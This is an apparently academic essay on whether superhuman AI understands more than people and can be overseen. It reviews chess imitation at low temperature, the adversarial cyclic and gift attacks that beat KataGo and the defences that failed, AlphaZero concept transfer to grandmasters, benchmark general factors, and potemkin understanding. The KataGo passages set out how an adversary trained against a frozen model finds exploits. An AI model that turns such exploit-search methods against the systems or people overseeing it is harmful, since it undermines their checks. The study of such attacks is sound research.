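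In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of removing noise. They trained small networks of 50 million weights each on games people played on the chess website Lichess in 2023. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. (A chess rating estimates a player's strength from their results, and higher is better.) Each network learned to continue the written record of a game, character by character. The researchers gave it no board, no rules and no information about which players were stronger.

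The crucial setting was the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the network chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move about as often as it predicts that the people in its training data would. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it rates most likely. For example, if 40% of weak players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, the network at a temperature of 1 blunders about 60% of the time, as the players do. Near zero, it almost always plays the best move, because more players choose that move than any single blunder.

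Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting, where every expert contributes equally to every question, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can never do better than the best expert. They also proved that lowering the temperature can be enough for the imitator to beat that expert. To test this in practice, they had each network play 300 games against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, set to reduced levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

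The researchers suspect that better players make less varied mistakes, so a vote cancels out fewer of them. In positions that came up often, moves varied most in the set of games by players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because few positions in the middle of a game come up more than once, so the comparison covers mostly openings and endgames.

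Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

Even at its best, the network that learned from players rated up to 1000 was slightly weaker than Stockfish at level 1. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. Their experiment supports a modest form of step 2 of the argument, since the networks outplayed everyone they had learned from without needing any idea those players lacked.

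But voting cannot be the whole explanation, because after about 15 moves most games reach a position that occurs nowhere else in the data, which leaves no votes to count. To benefit from other games, the network has to treat different positions as alike in the ways that matter, and doing this well takes some grasp of chess. Voting would also fail wherever most players made the same mistake. If 60% of them chose one blunder, the network would make it every time at a low temperature.

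### How a poor Go player beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, not from people, so its mistakes need not resemble theirs. Its network suggests likely moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to explore what might happen next. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to enclose territory. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. A player removes an enemy group from the board by filling the last empty point next to it.

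Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it could not see the weights. In ordinary self-play, a program plays against itself, so its opponent is equally strong and changes as it does. The adversary always played KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could therefore specialise in beating KataGo, even with strategies that would fail against other opponents.

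The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo's network could misjudge when passing was safe under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack no longer worked.

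Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a very different adversary. It first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures all of it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning remains high until many moves after its position has become hopeless.

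This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it searched 4,096 steps per move, a superhuman setting. Against the unpatched program, the attack won more than 97% of games at that setting and still won 72% when the program searched ten million steps per move. One likely reason more search did not fix the problem is that KataGo's search relies on the network's estimates. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is unlikely to look further until the capture is close.

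Ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, had argued that such circular results become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, but the cyclic attack is a clear exception.

As well as KataGo, the adversary beat Go programs it had never trained against. The *Vision transformer* page of the project's website lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can use the adversary's method without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs, and they describe it on their website as simple enough for an amateur.

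The title of an online post about the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, suggests that KataGo wasn't superhuman. KataGo is far better than any person who tries to win by playing good Go, but it can lose to an amateur who knows about the ring. That weakness is part of its performance too, but an average score over ordinary games doesn't reveal it.

### Three defences that failed

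A flaw in a Go AI can be hard to fix even when people can explain it to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and found a way to beat each one.

One defence was to train KataGo on positions that contained a ring. Since December 2022, its developer had started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions of this kind. With this training, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against newer networks, it began to win again.

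They also found an unrelated weakness. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even received an input marking the moves it forbids.

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo defeated nearly every adversary from earlier rounds, but it did much worse against the last adversary and against a new one that they trained separately.

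| Defence | What beat it | KataGo's search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples (network of December 2023) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples (network of December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written examples (network of May 2024) | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
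| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped to some extent. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the retrained cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Attacking the program that had been through the arms race also took more computation when that program searched deeply. Still, the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat.

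The remaining defence was a new kind of network. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, so they might have had trouble recognising a ring stretching across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program was just short of superhuman, and the cyclic attack beat it too. In the *Beyond the Board* discussion on the Alignment Forum, someone who had suspected that convolutional networks were the cause said they had probably been wrong.

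Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is the most likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never encounter the positions that would expose a false rule about when a group is safe. If so, the problem comes from the training method, which is the kind of reason needed to call a gap principled.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have nearly the right concepts, apart from one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The later experiments don't settle which is true. The gift attack supports the second possibility, but most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

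How KataGo handled those variations is more informative. The rings differ in size, position, and the shape of the stones inside them, but people find the differences slight and each variation about as easy to defend against as the next. KataGo learned to deal with the ones in its training and then lost to others. This resembles the faulty adding program whose limit moves by only a column or two with each round of training. KataGo could not carry over what it had learned to a closely related case, which is the sort of failure that Hills's account of understanding treats as important.

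Since 2024, nobody appears to have published a complete fix or a new test of the attack on recent networks. KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026. Greater strength alone is no reason to expect the weakness to be gone, because the networks that Tseng and colleagues beat were already far stronger than people.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The Go attacks exposed something that a superhuman program lacked. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for chess concepts that a program had learned and people didn't know. The researchers tried to extract these from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that also learned by self-play, and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

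They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that the network computes for each position. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred continuation always scored at least as high. In symbols, they found the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

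*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activity along the preferred and the rejected continuation. This procedure required no human description of what to look for.

It also produced many useless candidates, which the researchers removed in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it. This version trained on positions that illustrated the concept, then had to choose moves in new ones. That test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the originals.

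Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
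|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

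One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea useful but "not natural".

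Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned just to look for strange moves, though players at that level already do so. The researchers chose concepts that a pupil could learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could take in. They also found it hard to put some of the concepts into words.

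Still, the study counts against the idea that superhuman programs win only by calculating faster. The directions the researchers found connected plans in many different positions, and a weaker program and some of the best human players could both learn from examples of them. If understanding is an organised body of information, as some accounts hold, AlphaZero seems to have understood some things about chess that grandmasters did not. On Hills's account, it did not understand them, because it could only show more moves, and the grandmasters had to work out the reasons.

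Professional Go players may have learned from machines on a larger scale. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, they drew a network of stone groups and contested areas. The link between two of these was stronger if they were close together and if a randomly placed extra stone tended to change KataGo's forecast for both. Their measure, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

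The measure was fairly stable until 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top professional, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, much as the engines do. The timing suggests that they learned this from AI, although the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part with weaker programs such as Crazy Stone. A high value doesn't prove skill, since random moves produce even higher ones. Professionals appear to have adopted the engines' style of play without their accuracy. They still make more and more errors as these complicated fights build up, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low.

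### Who found the weakness

The Go studies give the four-step argument some support. A beginner can learn to see that KataGo's ring is in danger, so people understand something that a much stronger player misses. An overseer who saw one of these positions and had the power to correct KataGo's move could save the game.

But a program found the weakness. Professionals had been training with neural engines for years, yet the cyclic attack was found by an adversary trained with a large amount of computing power. Training KataGo had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and training the adversary took up to 14% as much. People understood the attack only afterwards, when they studied the adversary's games and worked out why it won. They then learned to use the attack and to defend against it. For oversight, this supports testing AI with other AI as much as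 it supports relying on human insight.

The hard part for people was knowing where to look. There are about 10¹⁷² possible positions in Go, and positions with a vulnerable ring may rarely arise when both sides try to play well. An overseer who watched thousands of ordinary games might never see KataGo make the mistake. Step 3 of the argument, that whoever understands more can catch errors the other misses, therefore also requires that the overseer come across the error or have some way to search for it.

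In the chess study, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only 13 of 52 puzzles before they had seen its solutions. If they had been overseeing the program, they might have overruled some of its best moves. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 also surprised Lee and the commentators, and it turned out to be exceptionally strong. KataGo's failure to defend its ring is just as surprising, but that mistake loses the game. An overseer can't tell a brilliant move from a blunder by how strange it looks, but in Go and chess, people can play the position out and see who wins.

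## What correlations between test scores show

KataGo and AlphaZero only play board games, whereas language models attempt many kinds of tasks. Researchers have looked for broad ability in language models by checking whether a model that does well on one test also does well on others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century, and many attribute the correlations they found to a general intelligence that contributes to every score.

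### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that scores on two tests show no tendency to rise or fall together and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

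When people's scores on many tests all correlate, a single statistical dimension, called a *general factor*, can account for much of the variation in those scores. A common way to find one is to calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

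This share follows from the correlations. Suppose *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, and rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. The tests then have a combined variance of *K*. The sum of a person's scores has a variance of *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*, because each test contributes 1 and each of the *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs of tests contributes *r*. Dividing by *K* makes the sum comparable with a single test, and dividing by the combined variance, which is also *K*, gives

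share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

For example, if one component accounts for 90% of the variance on five tests, then 0.9 = (1 + 4*r*) / 5, so *r* is 0.875.

Shares from different numbers of tests are hard to compare because, under the same formula, fewer tests give a larger share at the same correlation. Even five unrelated tests would give a share of 20%. The usual correlations between people's test scores, 0.45 to 0.50, would give 56–60% on five tests but only 50–54% on twelve.

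Spearman thought something like mental energy lay behind the pattern. Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. Suppose the mind has a thousand small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills, so people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5. Psychologists find roughly the same correlation, yet nobody in this example has any general ability. The general factor still helps predict people's education, job performance and health, as Krakauer notes, but a large stock of small skills could be useful in all of these too.

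### The general factor in language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The twelve tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, history, law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

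Two studies from 2026 also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with scores on all five of his main tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

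Krakauer compares his results with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, but that figure comes from a different kind of analysis, which separated out a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73 have a first component that accounts for at least 75% of the variance. By any of these measures, models' scores correlate more strongly than people's.

The tests may partly explain the high correlations. Ilić and Gignac point out that theirs were long, with a median of 300 questions, so luck affected the scores very little. The tests were also rather alike, and none measured spatial ability. But even the six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for people's scores on the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test.

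Krakauer claims that the general factor has been getting weaker. He grouped the models by release date and, within each period, analysed their scores on four tests: general knowledge, primary-school word problems, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share given by the formula | Share Krakauer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
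| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 developers all followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far each developer had taken it. Later, some developers specialised in code, and others trained models to reason at length before answering. He concludes that as models become more capable, their abilities are also becoming more varied, and that this moves them away from general intelligence as psychologists use the term.

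The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If we drew scores for four models on four tests at random, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test doesn't apply to this period, and no second dimension passes it in any analysis where it does apply.

The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, and adding a fifth test, on graduate-level science, gives a similar fall from 92% to 77%. But with seven or eight models in each period, chance could easily produce a difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73. The tests were also becoming too easy, which could explain a fall in the general factor. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another.

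Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. He infers that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because it leaves only how far each score is above or below the model's own overall level, and no model can be above its own average on everything. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 even without a trade-off, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

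### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Release dates similarly create correlations between language models' test scores, because developers design each new model to improve on the last. Krakauer estimated this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each test over time. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so the steady improvement of models explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

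Models also have much more in common with one another than people do, because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals. So 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would. Developers know which tests their customers and rivals will look at. If they work on all of those tests, scores will rise together even if the work on each test improves nothing else.

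Model size may also help explain why scores correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. A standard analysis produced one dominant general factor, which was moderately related to the number of weights in a model. When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, that factor split into two large ones. Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size.

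But two of Kearns's own results count against this conclusion. The factor split almost the same way when the analysis used the S-shaped curve but left out size, so the curve seems to have caused the split. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between people's scores on different tests.

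The general factor may be real even if size or training explains it, because a larger model that has learned from more text may be more able at many things. But correlations look the same whether training produced one general ability, a thousand separate skills, or a good memory for the kinds of question that tests contain. Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and say it remains to be determined whether models show intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training.

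### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

Suppose a French speaker and an English speaker know equally much about history and both take a history test in French. The French speaker will do better, so the test doesn't measure knowledge of history in the same way for both. Psychologists say that such a test lacks *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

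*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *X* is the score, *ξ* the level of the trait, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of scores.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait without first checking for this. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

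One way to check is to model the answer to each question as

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*,

where *α* is a constant, *ε* is noise, and *λ*, the *loading*, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If loadings differ between the groups, the question doesn't work in the same way for both. Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality test, which asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the answers. When the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained only 6%.

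The example concerns personality rather than ability, and it treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which the researchers admit is disputable. It shows that invariance can fail, but doesn't establish that it fails for tests of mathematics or medicine.

Sühr and colleagues accept that ordinary benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they would like researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, based on traits that distinguish one model from another. These tests could use experiments that are impossible with people, such as changing what a model has learned and retesting it.

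Tests designed only for AI would be of limited use for judging the four-step argument, though, because the argument compares AI with people. Some comparisons don't need measurement invariance. If a model correctly diagnoses 95 of 100 patients and a doctor correctly diagnoses 85 of them, the model did better on those patients, even if the two scores reflect different traits. Invariance matters once someone infers from the scores that the model understands medicine better than the doctor.

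That inference also depends on *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns describes two signs of it. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a model's scores on two mathematics tests are no more alike than its scores in mathematics and geography, there is little reason to think the mathematics tests measure mathematical ability in particular.

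Ilić and Gignac's results include a clear failure of this kind. Two of their short tests drew elementary mathematics questions from the same collection. Across the 591 models, scores on these tests correlated at only 0.35 with each other, but at 0.62 and 0.51 with scores on European history. Short tests are less reliable, which lowers their correlations, but this explains only part of the difference. So the two tests didn't mainly measure a shared ability to do elementary mathematics in these models.

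The way developers build benchmarks makes such failures likely. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that the makers of a good human test first define the ability they want to measure, then try to rule out everything else that could cause a high score. Benchmark makers usually collect a huge number of questions and hope that these represent the ability. But an ability such as mathematical reasoning applies to infinitely many situations, so nobody can show that even a huge collection covers all of it. Adding questions makes the score more precise but doesn't clarify what it measures.

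Looking at mistakes as well as total scores can help. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. People find this hard mainly because they forget which boxes they have opened. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard version with pictures, and nearly everyone scored close to 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several scored close to zero on the same version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of what was already in the picture.

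Across all three tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse in the conditions that people found harder. The other eight tended to do relatively well where people struggled, or their results showed no relation to people's difficulties. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest of the ten, so the difference between models and people may shrink as models improve. Models can evidently show a general factor without working the way people do.

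### Physics students who could solve the problems

People can also get high scores without understanding the subject. When a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, the two exert equal forces on each other, according to Newton's third law. Many students who can recite the law and use it in calculations still say that the truck exerts more force.

In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the *Force Concept Inventory*, a test made up of questions like this. It requires almost no calculation, and its wrong answers are ones that students commonly believe. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave it to students who had been doing well in his course, and one asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught them or how she really thought about such things. Mazur later set exam questions in pairs. One question might ask students to calculate the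 currents in a circuit, and the other might ask which bulbs would get brighter when someone closed a switch. Many students got the calculation right but the simpler question wrong.

Richard Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results on the inventory and a similar test from 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

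gain = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score).

The 14 traditionally taught courses had an average gain of 0.23, so a class that started at 50% would finish at about 62%. The average was 0.48 in the 48 courses where students regularly discussed questions and got immediate feedback. The courses were not randomly assigned to a teaching method, so keener teachers may explain some of the difference.

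Students can solve many traditional physics problems and still misunderstand the concepts. In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (2002), Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak studied 27 university students in Korea who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with the formulas and the mathematics, but they still had many of the familiar misconceptions about force and motion. The number of problems they had solved was hardly related to how well they understood the concepts. The sample was small, and the relationship may have been weak partly because students who find physics difficult solve more problems.

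These studies support step 2 of the argument, that an AI could outperform people without understanding more. If a person can solve a thousand mechanics problems without understanding force, a machine presumably could too. The studies also show that a lack of understanding can be easy to detect. The students failed when researchers asked different questions about the same subject, so a test could still measure the difference between them and experts. Finding the right questions may be harder with AI, because the inventory relies on knowing which mistakes people make.

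The physics studies are a warning about step 3, the claim that whoever understands more can catch errors the other misses. The people overseeing an AI will usually have qualified by passing exams. Some of them may be like Kim and Pak's students, able to do every calculation but still inclined to approve a wrong answer about the truck.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can rank people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the machine averages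 62.5 and the person 60. If scenes count twice as much as mathematics, the machine's average falls to about 52, while the person's stays at 60.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses that rarely go together in people. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent. For example, researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph by altering it so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks in such cases respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see, so the mistake doesn't show that the network never had the concept, as critics often conclude. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence.

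The other consequence is that doing well on one kind of test, such as an IQ test or the bar exam, is weaker evidence of broad ability in a machine than in a person.

The general factor is the obvious objection to their view. They say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but among language models the correlations are strong. On the benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, one number captured three quarters of the variance. So a single scale works rather well for comparing language models on tests like these.

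The general factor seems to predict scores less well on tests unlike those used to find it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on general benchmarks (*r* = 0.09), though with so few models, the true correlation could be fairly high. If researchers had included more tests like this from the start, they might have found a weaker general factor.

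### Breadth and depth

Correlations between test scores give some evidence of breadth. A model that beats another on nine benchmarks will probably beat it on a tenth of the same kind. This can help people choose a model for a new job, and it can help overseers judge which system is likely to acquire a dangerous skill first.

But correlations only describe differences among the models in the sample. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on one test wouldn't change them. So a strong general factor is compatible with all the models being far better than people at something, or with all of them being very bad at it. This method can't detect a weakness that every model shares, which is the kind of weakness that would matter most if people relied on one AI to check another.

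Correlations also can't show how deeply a model understands anything. Suppose two groups of biology students take the same ten exams. The better students in one group have memorised more formulas, like Strevens's impatient student, while the better students in the other can derive more of them. If every exam kept to situations that the formulas cover, both groups could produce the same scores, and therefore the same correlations and general factor.

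## Tests on altered and unfamiliar tasks

An examiner could distinguish the two groups of biology students by asking questions that no memorised formula covers. Researchers test AI on the same principle, by changing a task while keeping its underlying workings the same. A system's performance should fall if it has only learned the usual cases, but not if it understands those workings.

Some testers alter a well-known problem. Others ask a system to use a concept it has just defined correctly, or put it in an unfamiliar environment where it must discover the rules.

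### Altering a known problem

In an old puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. If a tester replaces the three with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain, the answer is still seven. If the tester changes the boat so that it can carry all three at once, the answer is one. Anyone who understands why the original puzzle takes seven crossings will see this immediately, but a system that has only memorized the answer may still give seven.

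A system may score lower on altered problems because they take more work, rather than because it lacks understanding. Suppose a system gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time. It will solve about 90% of five-step problems (0.98⁵) but only about 82% of ten-step problems (0.98¹⁰), even though it understands the method equally well in both cases.

A model may also do better on the original problems because it trained on their answers. Its score on the altered ones is then the better measure of what it can do, and that score may still be higher than people's. So a tester has to give the altered problems to people as well. KataGo's losses to slightly different rings are informative because people handle one ring about as easily as another.

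### Defining a concept and using it

A few well-chosen questions can usually show whether a person has understood a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

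They make the idea precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of questions such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every question *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who gets the whole keystone set right must therefore have the correct interpretation. This inference fails for a language model if the model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, because it might then agree with *c* on every exam question and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem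 with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the researchers had the model use the concept by judging whether an example fitted it, producing an example under certain constraints, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

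| Task | Answers that were wrong | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples (guessing gives 50%) | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Producing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The models' error rate for judging examples was about 0.28, but the published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the rate so that pure guessing would score 1. The doubling is defensible because a model that guesses is still right half the time, but a reader who takes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers will think the models made twice as many errors as they did.

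The researchers also measured *incoherence*, meaning how often a model contradicts itself. They had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Halving the reported scores, which were doubled here too, gives an average rate of 11%, with about 32% for GPT-4o and 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than most of the others at producing examples and was among the worst at editing them, so a model can evidently be consistent and still wrong.

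A model's incoherence gives people little advantage in overseeing it. If a model can detect in a separate query that its own lines don't rhyme, a second copy can catch the mistake without a person's help. Consistent errors would give people more of an advantage, because a copy would tend to repeat them.

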